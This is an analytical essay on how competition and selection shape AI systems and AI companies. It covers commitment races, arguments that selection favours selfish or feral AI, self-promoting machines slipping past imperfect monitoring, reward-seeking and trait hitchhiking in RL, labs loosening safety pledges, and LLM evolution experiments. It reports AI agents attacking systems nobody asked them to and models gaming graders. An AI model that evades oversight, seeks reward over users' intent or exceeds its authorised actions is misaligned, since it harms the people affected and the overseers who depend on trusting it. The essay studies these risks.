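In the race models, selection acts on developers, because others imitate the successful ones. It could also act on the AI systems they build, if some systems spread while others fall out of use. This idea is nearly as old as Darwin's theory. *The selfish machine* cites the novelist Samuel Butler's 1863 prediction that machines would one day hold "the real supremacy over the world". Recent writers disagree about which traits would spread among AI systems, and most of their arguments are not about threats.

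### Racing to commit first

In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo described how an AI system might become a threat-maker without any selection. He considered agents that choose purely by expected consequences and ignore how a situation came about. Such an agent is a bully, because it will threaten anyone it expects to give in. It is also a coward, because once someone else has made a credible threat, it does better to give in, unless that would invite many more threats. When two of these agents meet, the one that commits first gets its way, so both have a reason to commit quickly.

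An agent commits "first" if it binds itself before learning what its rival has committed to, regardless of which agent acts earlier in time. The rival's commitment then cannot sway it, whereas an agent that learns of the commitment before deciding has to adapt to it. Thinking about the rival therefore becomes a disadvantage, and agents may commit before they understand what they are committing to.

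In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each resolve to punish bullies, but they have different ideas of a fair demand. Suppose they have to divide 90 hours on a supercomputer, and the first could use all 90 while the second could use at most 45. The Nash bargaining solution maximizes the product of their gains, which gives them 45 hours each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could use, so the first gets 60 hours and the second gets 30. If the first has bound itself to fight for 60 and the second for 45, their demands add up to 105 hours, so they fight.

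Kokotajlo gave several reasons why the problem might be worse among AI systems than among people. A system might bind itself just by changing its code, and others might find the change easy to verify. It might also be harder to retaliate against and might care less about its reputation. He described his claims as weakly held and was not certain that the problem was big.

A common reply is that wiser agents would refuse to reward commitments to attack. In a hawk-dove contest with a prize of 4 and an injury penalty of 10, an agent can share with everyone and get 2 each time, or commit to attacking. Attacking gains 4 against opponents who yield and loses an average of 3 against those who refuse. If refusers share with anyone who does not threaten them, committing to attack is better than sharing only when fewer than two in seven opponents refuse.

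But refusal protects an agent only if the threatener learns of it before committing to the threat. If the threatener has already committed, refusing loses 3 and yielding loses nothing. Refusal is also a commitment, and the threatener can use the same reasoning to justify its own, since it would lose its bargaining power if it backed down whenever someone refused. The two systems fighting over the supercomputer had both resolved never to give in to threats.

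Kokotajlo's argument gives a reason to expect commitment but little reason to expect the other two traits. An agent can rush to commit even if it dislikes both fights and gambles, although one that dreaded a clash of commitments would have more reason to wait. Selection would favor early committers only if developers or users copied them more often than other systems. Their advantage would then shrink as they became common and met each other, as it does for Hawks.

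### Selection for selfishness

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, made the best-known argument that selection itself will produce dangerous systems. It has three main premises:

1. AI systems will vary, later ones will resemble earlier ones, and some will spread faster than others.
2. Competition will make companies and governments adopt whatever works best, and will weaken their control over which traits spread.
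3. Selfish systems will then spread faster than unselfish ones.

He concludes that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish, meaning that they will behave in ways that spread their own kind at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. A male lion that kills another male's cubs is selfish in this sense, because their mother is then ready to mate sooner.

The first premise is easy to accept, since developers build new models from old ones, customers adapt them to different tasks, and competitors imitate the successful ones. For the second, Hendrycks points to the history of the field. Engineers could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Developers have since moved to systems that learn for themselves, which can do far more but are much harder to understand. This history shows that developers will give up transparency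 for performance, but not that selfish systems outperform unselfish ones.

For the third premise, Hendrycks compares a system told never to break the law with one told not to get caught. The second can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when that is profitable. He also argues that a system that is easy to switch off is less likely to last than one so entangled in its owner's business that switching it off would be painful. He doubts that kinship or the exchange of favours, which sustain kindness among animals and people, would protect humans from systems that outclass them.

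In the law-breaking example, selection favours systems with fewer constraints, but a commitment to carry out threats is an extra constraint. A system that weighs the fine against the profit is flexible, and one that had to carry out every threat would lose options much as one that had to obey every law would. Selfishness doesn't imply a taste for risk either, since a system that tends to preserve itself has a lot to lose from a reckless gamble. The argument gives some support to selection for willingness to fight, but a system may spread more easily by making itself useful. Selection here acts mainly on whole models, and the pressure comes from competition between companies.

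### Dogs, airlines and feral machines

In *The selfish machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions for selection, but note that dog breeding does too. People have bred many dogs for meekness and obedience, partly by killing aggressive ones or keeping them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks's conclusion requires blind selection, in which nobody chooses which individuals reproduce.

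AI development also differs from natural evolution because engineers borrow ideas from competitors, make large changes at once and have some idea what the changes will do. They can score a system directly for the traits they want. At OpenAI, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues built a set of realistic situations for training models in truthfulness, risk awareness and corrigibility (readiness to accept correction). They wanted to know whether the good behaviour would carry over to situations outside the training.

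Market competition can still favor safety. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer because passengers want safety, regulators insist on it and an accident can ruin a company. Boudry and Friederich make a similar argument about nuclear power. They acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate because it has many uses and its workings are obscure. On the obscurity, they reply that breeders tamed animals for thousands of years without knowing about DNA.

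A system might also hide its selfishness to avoid being weeded out. Boudry and Friederich reply that it would already have to be selfish to do so, and that selfishness would have to build up over many generations without developers noticing and reacting. They do not rule out a disaster caused by a deceptive system that became selfish in some other way.

They stress that "domesticated" does not mean "safe". Some people breed dogs to fight, and an army might select the deadliest AI systems while keeping full control of which ones it copies. The same point applies to threats. Someone who hires an AI system to negotiate wants it to obey him and be tough on the other side. If a visibly stubborn negotiator wins better deals, customers will choose it, much as firm owners can profit from paying managers to oversell. Because breeding protects the breeder, it could favour both docility towards users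 and commitment against everyone else.

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one case. If AI systems copied themselves without human supervision and competed for computing time and money over many generations, selection could make them dominant, self-preserving and hard to switch off. Such systems would be feral, like farm animals that escape and choose their own mates. Even then, very intelligent systems might plan their own evolution instead of leaving it to blind selection.

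In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry drew a similar line between "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without them. They noted that AI systems could pass on what they had learned, which most animals cannot do genetically, and so evolve very fast. According to HUN-REN, the Hungarian research network, they recommended complete, centralised human control over AI reproduction. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry welcomed the paper but thought the danger was further off than it suggests.

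Willingness to fight would do best under feral competition, though the population would not necessarily consist entirely of fighters. If fights damaged both sides and a loser could retreat and try elsewhere, some systems would still do better by yielding, as Doves do.

### Machines that make machines

Human control of AI reproduction may be weaker than it looks if buyers cannot tell what they are reproducing. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models an economy in which firms choose how much electricity each machine gets, and the machine's software determines how its output is split between new machines and goods for people. The software copies itself onto every machine it makes. Each machine lasts one round of production.

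Suppose there are 100 units of electricity, and that *H* machines together produce 400*H*/(*H* + 100) units of output. People do best with 100 machines. These produce 200 units, of which 100 replace the machines and 100 are goods, so each machine makes one copy of itself and one unit of goods.

Now a copying error produces a machine that makes 1.1 copies of itself and 0.9 units of goods. If buyers cannot recognise it, it gets as much electricity as the others. Its descendants multiply by 1.1 each round while ordinary machines only replace themselves. As machines accumulate, each gets less electricity and produces less. The only stable outcome has 300 machines, which use all their output to replace themselves and leave nothing for people.

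If buyers can read the software perfectly, the market can prevent self-promoting machines from spreading. If copies of such a machine sell for nothing, a firm that owns one gains nothing from extra copies, so it supplies too little electricity for the machine to make more than one copy. Perfect transparency does not guarantee this outcome, however. A self-promoting machine would still spread if all machines sold at the same price, even though everyone could recognise it.

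Ely and Szentes's main result is that even slightly imperfect transparency makes the efficient outcome unstable. In this version of the model, buyers see a noisy reading of how many machines the seller's machine made. For example, readings might be off by up to 0.1 in either direction, with larger errors steadily rarer. An ordinary machine then never has a reading above 1.1, so a higher reading identifies a self-promoter. The example assumes the worst case for the self-promoter, in which the market destroys all its copies whenever this happens.

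| Copies made | Chance of detection | Average number of surviving copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 12.5% | 0.919 |
| 1.02 | 2% | 0.9996 |
| 1.01 | 0.5% | 1.005 |
| 1.001 | 0.005% | 1.0009 |

If the machine makes half as many extra copies, its advantage halves but its chance of detection falls to a quarter. A small enough deviation therefore always spreads, for the same mathematical reason that a slight bias could spread among competing firms.

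Better monitoring still slows the spread of deviations considerably. In this example, the fastest-spreading deviation doubles in about 140 rounds, and would take about 14,000 if readings were ten times as accurate. Ely and Szentes call both cases unstable, but the second gives people far more time to notice that output is shifting from goods to machines. Their model does not let people rewrite the software once they notice.

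The proof also depends on the largest errors being very rare. It would fail if every error up to 0.1 were equally likely, because a machine that made 1.01 copies would then face a 5 per cent chance of detection for a 1 per cent gain.

These machines promote themselves, but they do not threaten anyone, take gambles or start fights. They are more like Lewontin's fast-dividing bacteria than Kahn's driver, because their success does not depend on a rival giving way. The model therefore shows how selection among whole systems can work against human interests, but it does not show selection favoring any of the three traits.

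Making AI systems more transparent would help to control self-promoting machines, which spread because buyers cannot see what they are. It could also make threats more effective, because a commitment to carry out a threat works only on opponents who can see it.

### A warning about competitive training

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) comes closer to the three traits, warning that training AI systems in competition with each other could select for vengefulness, aggression and risk-seeking. Vengefulness is a form of commitment, because a vengeful agent carries out its threats even when it would be better off not doing so. Aggression corresponds to willingness to fight, and risk-seeking to an extreme form of risk tolerance.

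Hammond and colleagues write that the main selection pressure on today's leading systems is gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model to improve its training score. They think other pressures could become more important, such as developers and users replacing models that perform poorly in use. Interaction with other adapting systems could strengthen these pressures.

The warning is weak evidence about AI. It draws on an analogy with human evolution, and Hammond and colleagues write only that evolutionary pressures can "arguably" help to explain human dispositions. They present the danger as a possibility that needs study. "Competitive training" is also too broad to predict all three traits, because in biologists' and economists' models each trait arises under different conditions.

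| Trait | Competition favours it when | Example in training |
|---|---|---|
| Vengefulness | Opponents can foresee it and back off | Repeated games against partners that learn |
| Aggression | Opponents yield, or hurting one of a few rivals improves an agent's rank | Scoring two systems by the difference between their results |
| Risk-seeking | Only the best result among many counts | Keeping one system out of hundreds |

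A training programme might meet one of these conditions but not the others. For example, two systems scored only on the difference between their results could become spiteful without becoming risk-seeking. Researchers have begun to test such predictions on language models in selection experiments and simulated crises.

### What spreads during training

The mathematics of selection can describe a single training run, even though the run has no parents or offspring. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains that some learning rules, when each step is very small, follow the replicator dynamics. Biologists use this equation for competing types in a population, and in both cases whatever does better than average grows.

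The Price equation describes how the average level of a trait changes. In its simplest form, when each individual passes on its trait unchanged, it is

change in average trait = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄*

where *z* is the trait, *w* is fitness and *w̄* is average fitness. The covariance, Cov, is positive if individuals with more of the trait tend to have higher fitness.

Suppose a model learning to negotiate makes a threat in 20 per cent of its attempts. Attempts with a threat score 3 on average, and the others score 2. The average score is 2.2, and the covariance between making a threat and the score is 0.2 × 0.8 × (3 − 2) = 0.16. If each kind of attempt grows in proportion to its score, the share of attempts with a threat rises by 0.16 / 2.2, or about 7 percentage points. Actual training algorithms take smaller steps and use different formulas.

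A trait can spread under selection without causing high scores. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers trained a very simple system in which they could calculate every quantity exactly. They rewarded the quality of its actions and added a trait that had no effect on the reward. Between versions, they varied only how common the trait was at first and how strongly it correlated with quality. The trait spread when its correlation with the reward was positive and declined when the correlation was negative, and the Price equation tracked the changes closely. The researchers also tested the equation on small language models.

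Hitchhiking could spread any of the three traits. If a model's most skilful negotiating styles also happened to be its most vengeful, training could make the model more vengeful even if vengefulness never won it a concession.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, 2026) introduced a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning (RL). The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward for its own sake.

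In the simplified model of *Physics of RL*, enough variety in tasks lets reward-seeking (working out what the grader wants) win even if it is very rare at first. Suppose developers score a model 10,000 times. With ten kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind has about 1,000 chances to earn reward, while reward-seeking has 10,000. With 1,000 kinds, each trick has about ten chances, but reward-seeking still has 10,000.

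The evidence for this in real models is mixed. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of one OpenAI model from different stages of RL and taught each that its grader rewarded one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions were more likely to do what the grader rewarded. However, vigji (2026) tried the method on the open model Olmo 3 in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* and did not find the effect. A system favoured by training might also seek something other than reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes other possibilities, such as seeking the return on a single action, and does not single out reward-seeking as especially likely.

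A reward-seeker is a flexible type, since it would carry out a costly threat only if it expected the grader to reward it for doing so. But varied training could also favour a general habit of standing firm, if partners gave way in most tasks. Such a habit would resemble the single attitude towards others that DiGiovanni and his colleagues found in simulated agents that had to play many games.

Whether a threat earns reward depends on the training partners. If a model trains on the hawk-dove contest against copies of itself, its attack rate settles at 40 per cent, the same level as the share of Hawks. If its partners always yielded, training would keep pushing the rate towards 100 per cent, and the model would never lose reward by fighting.

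Gambling has no such built-in advantage. If a risky method and a safe one have the same average reward, their covariance with reward is zero and neither tends to spread. The scoring rule can change this. If a task rewards only scores above 90 out of 100, a safe method that always scores 80 earns nothing, while a risky one that averages 50 but exceeds 90 one time in ten earns some reward, so training strengthens it.

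## 2023 to 2026: AI companies' safety commitments under competition

Competition can make an industry less cautious in two ways. Cautious companies may lose money, customers or staff until they fail, which is selection. Or they may survive by becoming less cautious, which is adaptation.

Suppose five companies score 4 for caution and five others score 2, so the average is 3. If the cautious five go bankrupt, the average falls to 2. It also falls to 2 if nobody goes bankrupt and the cautious five copy the others. The full Price equation keeps these apart by adding a second term to the simple version:

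change in average trait = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* + E(*w*Δ*z*)/*w̄*

Here Δ*z* is the change within each company, and E is the average across companies. A fall caused by bankruptcies appears entirely in the first term, and a fall caused by copying appears entirely in the second. The difference matters because companies that changed course can change back when the pressure eases.

### The promises of 2023

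In September 2023 Anthropic publicly promised not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) repeats the promise. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pausing if its models reached the next level of danger before adequate safeguards were ready.

The promises were conditional. If a model could help someone make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic would have to add stricter protection against misuse and theft. Anthropic described the first levels of protection in detail and left the later ones largely blank, hoping to fill them in once it knew more.

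This was a commitment in Schelling's sense, but a weak one. Unlike the house buyer in his example, Anthropic would not have owed a third party a forfeit for breaking it. Anthropic wrote the policy, judged its own compliance and could change the text.

Anthropic (2026) later wrote that it had hoped the policy would force its own staff to finish safeguards before a launch, and that rivals would copy it in a "race to the top". In terms of the race models, Anthropic was betting that caution by one company would lead to caution by others. The bet partly succeeded. Within a few months, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks, and governments in California, New York and the European Union later began to require such documents. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on its third level of safeguards, including filters that block dangerous chemical and biological content, and found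 the burden reasonable.

### Clauses about rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the release of any model with a "High" capability for severe harm until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development. An internal safety group makes recommendations, which the company's leaders can reject.

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework allowing it to adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to stay more protective than the other developer.

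These conditions prevent OpenAI from weakening its safeguards secretly, but still allow it to weaken them a lot. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 80 on some scale and a rival releases a dangerous system with safeguards of 40. OpenAI could drop to 50 and still be the more protective of the two. If every company had the same clause, all the others could lower their safeguards almost to the level of the least careful one, much as the least careful developer sets the risk for everyone in Polborn's model. The condition about overall risk may not stop them, because once one dangerous system is on the market, a second may add little risk.

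Anthropic made a bigger change in February 2026, when it replaced its policy with a third version that separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It no longer promises to do the second part alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the reason as a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The company admits that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

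Anthropic gave other reasons in its announcement. Its tests could no longer settle whether a model was dangerous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could not argue that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to prove that the risk was high. Governments were moving slowly and had shifted their focus to competitiveness. A single company might also be unable to meet the later requirements on its own. The research organisation RAND judged that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

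Of these reasons, only the collective action problem is about competition. A monopolist would also have struggled with ambiguous tests and hackers it couldn't stop. But Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, emphasized rivals when he told TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead", as quoted in modelrepublic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

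An appendix to the new policy lists what Anthropic still promises, depending on its competitors.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Delay as long as needed to show that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that all competitors with such models have contained the risk | Match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it can |
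| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The table leaves out a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic does not promise to delay in such a race, though a close race is one of the dangerous cases in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Anthropic keeps some protections whatever its rivals do, including those it activated in 2025, so it has not promised to match a careless rival in everything. The July 2026 version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), still contains the appendix.

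In July 2024, according to modelrepublic, the critics Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. They argued that investors and suppliers of computing power, who pay for training runs costing billions, would not tolerate promises that cut into returns. Anthropic blames the behaviour of other developers, which is a more flattering explanation. Either explanation would lead to the same revision, so the revision is not evidence for one over the other.

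### Who has lost ground?

The broadest outside review is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, asked seven experts to grade nine leading companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. The panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

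The same review offers little evidence that caution drives companies out of business. On a scale where 4.0 is an A, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01. The lowest scores were 0.65 for xAI, 0.47 for the Chinese company DeepSeek and 0.33 for the French company Mistral. None of these grades is good, but the top-ranked companies for safety are also among the strongest commercially. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026), a sharp critic of Anthropic, wrote in September that the company was winning the race, with two profitable quarters in a row.

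The change up to the summer of 2026 came from companies adapting. All nine were still competing, and the four that had retreated from their safety commitments had done so by rewriting them. In the Price equation, the second term (change within companies) is negative, while the first (selection among companies) is near zero or even positive. Anthropic's case is more unusual because it adapted to a competitive defeat that it expected but had not suffered.

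The grades measure caution only roughly. They rest mostly on what companies choose to publish, and a rich company can afford more safety staff and longer reports, so success may lead to good grades rather than the other way round. The Institute also graded only leading companies, so the grades cannot show whether caution kept other developers from becoming leaders.

### A customer that wanted fewer limits

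Customers can select for recklessness directly by buying from whoever imposes the fewest conditions. The clearest case is Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all reversed earlier bans on military use between 2024 and 2026. Anthropic kept limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use. In February 2026, Anthropic refused and lost the contract. xAI had committed to military work "without ideological constraints".

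Voss (2026), in *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines*, reports that the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic and that a federal judge ruled the blacklisting unlawful in August. A blacklisting can do more damage than a lost contract because it can also frighten off other customers. If the ruling stands, it limits how heavily the Pentagon can penalise a supplier for saying no, though the Pentagon can still choose not to buy from that supplier.

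If every customer had behaved like the Pentagon, companies with such limits would have had to drop them or fail. Anthropic had enough other customers to keep its limits and stay in business. A smaller developer that depended on one government contract might not have been able to do both.

The dispute also shows that commitment need not be reckless. Anthropic had committed itself to restraint, and when the other side tested that commitment, it kept to it and accepted the loss, as a committed party must. This happened within days of its giving up the promise to pause alone. A pause achieves much less if others carry on, whereas Anthropic can keep its own system out of autonomous weapons even if a competitor builds them.

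Limits on how an AI system is used are harder to enforce when nobody can see whether someone has breached them. In June 2026 journalists asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about a strike in Iran that had reportedly killed around 120 children. He said he did not know how the military had used the company's system, but maintained that it had not breached Anthropic's limits because a human had made the final decision.

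### Staff who leave and staff who join

A company can also become less cautious when cautious employees leave. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter that month, he warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left, calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

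Selection can happen inside a company, even one that thrives, when employees who would object to a rushed release leave. If 300 of a company's 1,000 employees would object, 100 of them leave, and only 20 of their 100 replacements would object, the share falls from 30 to 22 per cent without anyone changing their mind. The industry keeps an objector who moves to a rival but loses one who follows Bengio's advice. That advice therefore makes sense only if departures slow the companies down, or move the public, enough to outweigh the speed the companies gain by losing internal critics.

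Coxon's departure had an effect outside the company. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that the industry called for a slowdown in the days after his warning. But two prominent resignations give almost no information about the mix of people who stayed.

Amodei (2026) describes the opposite effect in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the press. If he is right, competition for staff rewards caution and leads other companies to imitate it. But he is describing his own company's strategy, and he gives no figures.

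### September 2026: the calls to slow down

By early summer, leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all said they could support a pause. The Future of Life Institute pointed out how conditional this support was. Several well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, would have to stop at the same time under terms that all could verify, and nobody offered to stop first.

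On 12 September Amodei offered to go first on one point. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for a change of mind. AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
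2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone. The other two depend on other people.

Elon Musk (whose company SpaceX owns xAI), Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind quickly endorsed the essay, all in a span of nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Altman also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do. According to ABC News, he promised to follow Anthropic on evaluators and said that OpenAI did not need to wait for a new law or an exemption from competition rules before acting on safety.

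If speed is a strategic complement, as the race models suggest, one company's promise of caution should lead others to be more cautious too. The other companies did follow, but on the easiest step, which was letting in evaluators. A company that does this loses some privacy but none of its lead. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their appeals would look like an attempt to shape regulation in their own favour.

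The companies also had other possible motives. Berkowitz notes that the midterm elections were 51 days away, that legislators were demanding action, and that a public show of restraint might be the companies' only way to avoid harsher rules. Amodei also limited his own proposal, saying that American companies could slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects, or those projects would overtake them. In the first row of its appendix, Anthropic applies the same logic to companies instead of countries.

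Voss reports that in August, before any of these statements, OpenAI paused its largest reinforcement learning run after cybersecurity researchers rated the model GPT-6 Astra "Critical" under the company's own framework. Some business customers lost access in the middle of tasks. If that account is right, OpenAI kept the kind of promise companies made in 2023 even though it disrupted training and customers' work, and despite a clause about rivals that might have given it an excuse not to.

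### What followed by December

The first joint result of a call to slow down was an agreement with the White House on 29 September, which let AI companies continue development subject to inspection. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI as signatories to a four-point plan built on independent audits and internal controls. The plan left the companies to regulate themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

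OpenAI backed a House bill that would require leading companies to accept outside evaluators. In November Amodei proposed broader legislation, including speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and announced that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following such rules voluntarily. He still considered a halt neither feasible nor desirable. Stan (2026) reported on 6 December, in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, that the signatories would hire outside auditors by the end of the month, and that control standards and board reviews were due in January.

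These are adaptations too, this time towards caution, and they came quickly once the public and politicians were paying attention. But they are easier to reverse than a bankruptcy. Four companies had already weakened their pledges to pause by the summer, and an audit promised in September could be weakened too if it delayed products while a rival was selling similar ones.

### Tying the company's hands

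Anthropic has responded to investor pressure by adopting a corporate structure that gives investors little say. Fortune described the structure after the company filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold the company's stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, the seven founders control 50.1 per cent of the vote through a single share held by their holding company. They lose that control once the holding company has had fewer than three of them in it for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date but can be amended.

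This blocks one route for selection, because shareholders who wanted faster growth could not vote in a bolder board. That somewhat weakens Hermle and Leicht's argument. But investors could still refuse to buy the shares, suppliers of computing power could still refuse to sell, and customers could still leave.

The structure also determines who makes Anthropic's decisions, but those people can still choose to slow down or speed up. Kahn's driver, by contrast, gives up the ability to steer by throwing the steering wheel out of the window. The company's rules let the board change the safety policy after consulting the trust, and the promise to pause unilaterally was removed under those rules. A rival can learn from the October filing that investors cannot force Anthropic to hurry, but not that Anthropic will wait.

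### Letting outsiders watch

Outside evaluators can help show rivals that a company is keeping its promise. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had employee-like access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow cuts. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These four groups publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

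Access inside the company matters because the danger may begin before a product is released. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI's outside testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. Its panel also complained that some developers pay the people who test their models.

In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology says that outside testers cannot change a company's behaviour without other tools, such as agreed standards and a duty for the company to fix the problems they find. Unlike the punisher in Han and colleagues' model, METR's staff cannot directly slow down a company that breaks its promises. They depend on customers, courts or legislators to act on what they publish.

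Evaluators could be more useful for promises that depend on what rivals do. In the second row of its appendix, Anthropic promises to match its competitors if it has strong evidence that they have all contained the risk, but it concedes that it will often lack the information to tell. Credible evaluators inside every leading company could supply that evidence, and the promise would then apply. They could also find that one competitor is careless, in which case Anthropic would not have promised to wait in a close race.

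## 2024 to 2026: language models in selection experiments and crisis games

Researchers can copy, compare and discard language models by the hundred. This lets them approximate an experiment nobody can run on the AI industry itself, which is to rerun it with different companies and see which kind lasts. They can also put two models in a simulated crisis and see whether either backs down.

### Breeding agents by their instructions

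Vallinder and Hughes ran one of the first of these experiments in 2024. Their agents played the donor game, in which a player can give something up so that another player gains more than the giver loses, and givers benefit only through reputation. In each of ten generations, the better-scoring half survived, and newcomers wrote strategies after reading the survivors' advice. Cooperation rose among agents built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell among those built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and showed no reliable trend among those built on Google's Gemini 1.5.

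Selection may not have caused these changes. If a model tends to make strategies kinder whenever it rewrites them, cooperation will rise even when survivors are chosen at random. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledged that they could not rule this out. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment that could rule out this explanation.

Twenty agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered arithmetic questions for 25 rounds. They differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before each task. Each agent started with 1,000 units of money, earned 100 per answer and went bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. A new agent replaced each bankrupt one, using a reworded copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable agents.

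In one market a wrong answer cost 500, so an agent needed to be right 80 per cent of the time to break even. In another, wrong answers cost nothing, but each token (a word or part of a word) an agent wrote cost 1, so it could afford only 100 tokens per answer. A third population had no money, and the experimenters removed two agents at random each round.

| | Correct answers, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
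|---|---|---|
| **Mistakes cost money** | 37%, 94% | 312, 443 |
| **Tokens cost money** | 37%, 10% | 309, 160 |
| **No selection** | 38%, 67% | 310, 383 |

Accuracy seemed to rise even without selection, although with only ten runs this could be luck. With selection, accuracy was clearly higher than in that population in the first market and clearly lower in the second. The second market did not reward mistakes, but it selected for short answers, and agents that wrote less also skipped the working, which made their arithmetic worse. The agents did not plan this, since they never learned the payment rule, got no feedback and had no memory.

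Selection also depleted the variation it acts on. In eight of the ten runs where tokens cost money, every agent left at the end descended from a single founder.

### Repeated prisoner's dilemmas

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven evolutionary tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two players who cooperate earn 3 points each per round, and two who defect earn 1 each. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other gets nothing. Most tournaments began with 24 agents, two copies each of ten classic computer strategies and two language models. The models made almost 32,000 decisions and wrote a reason for each.

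After each phase, Payne and Alloui-Cros multiplied the number of agents using each strategy by the square of the ratio of that strategy's score to the average. A strategy that scored 20 per cent above average grew by 44 per cent, before rounding to whole agents.

They also varied the chance that a match would end after each round. A tit-for-tat player cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. If the chance of ending is 10 per cent, an agent that always cooperates with such a player can expect about 29 points, and one that always defects about 14. If the chance is 75 per cent, the cooperator can expect 4 points and the defector about 5.3.

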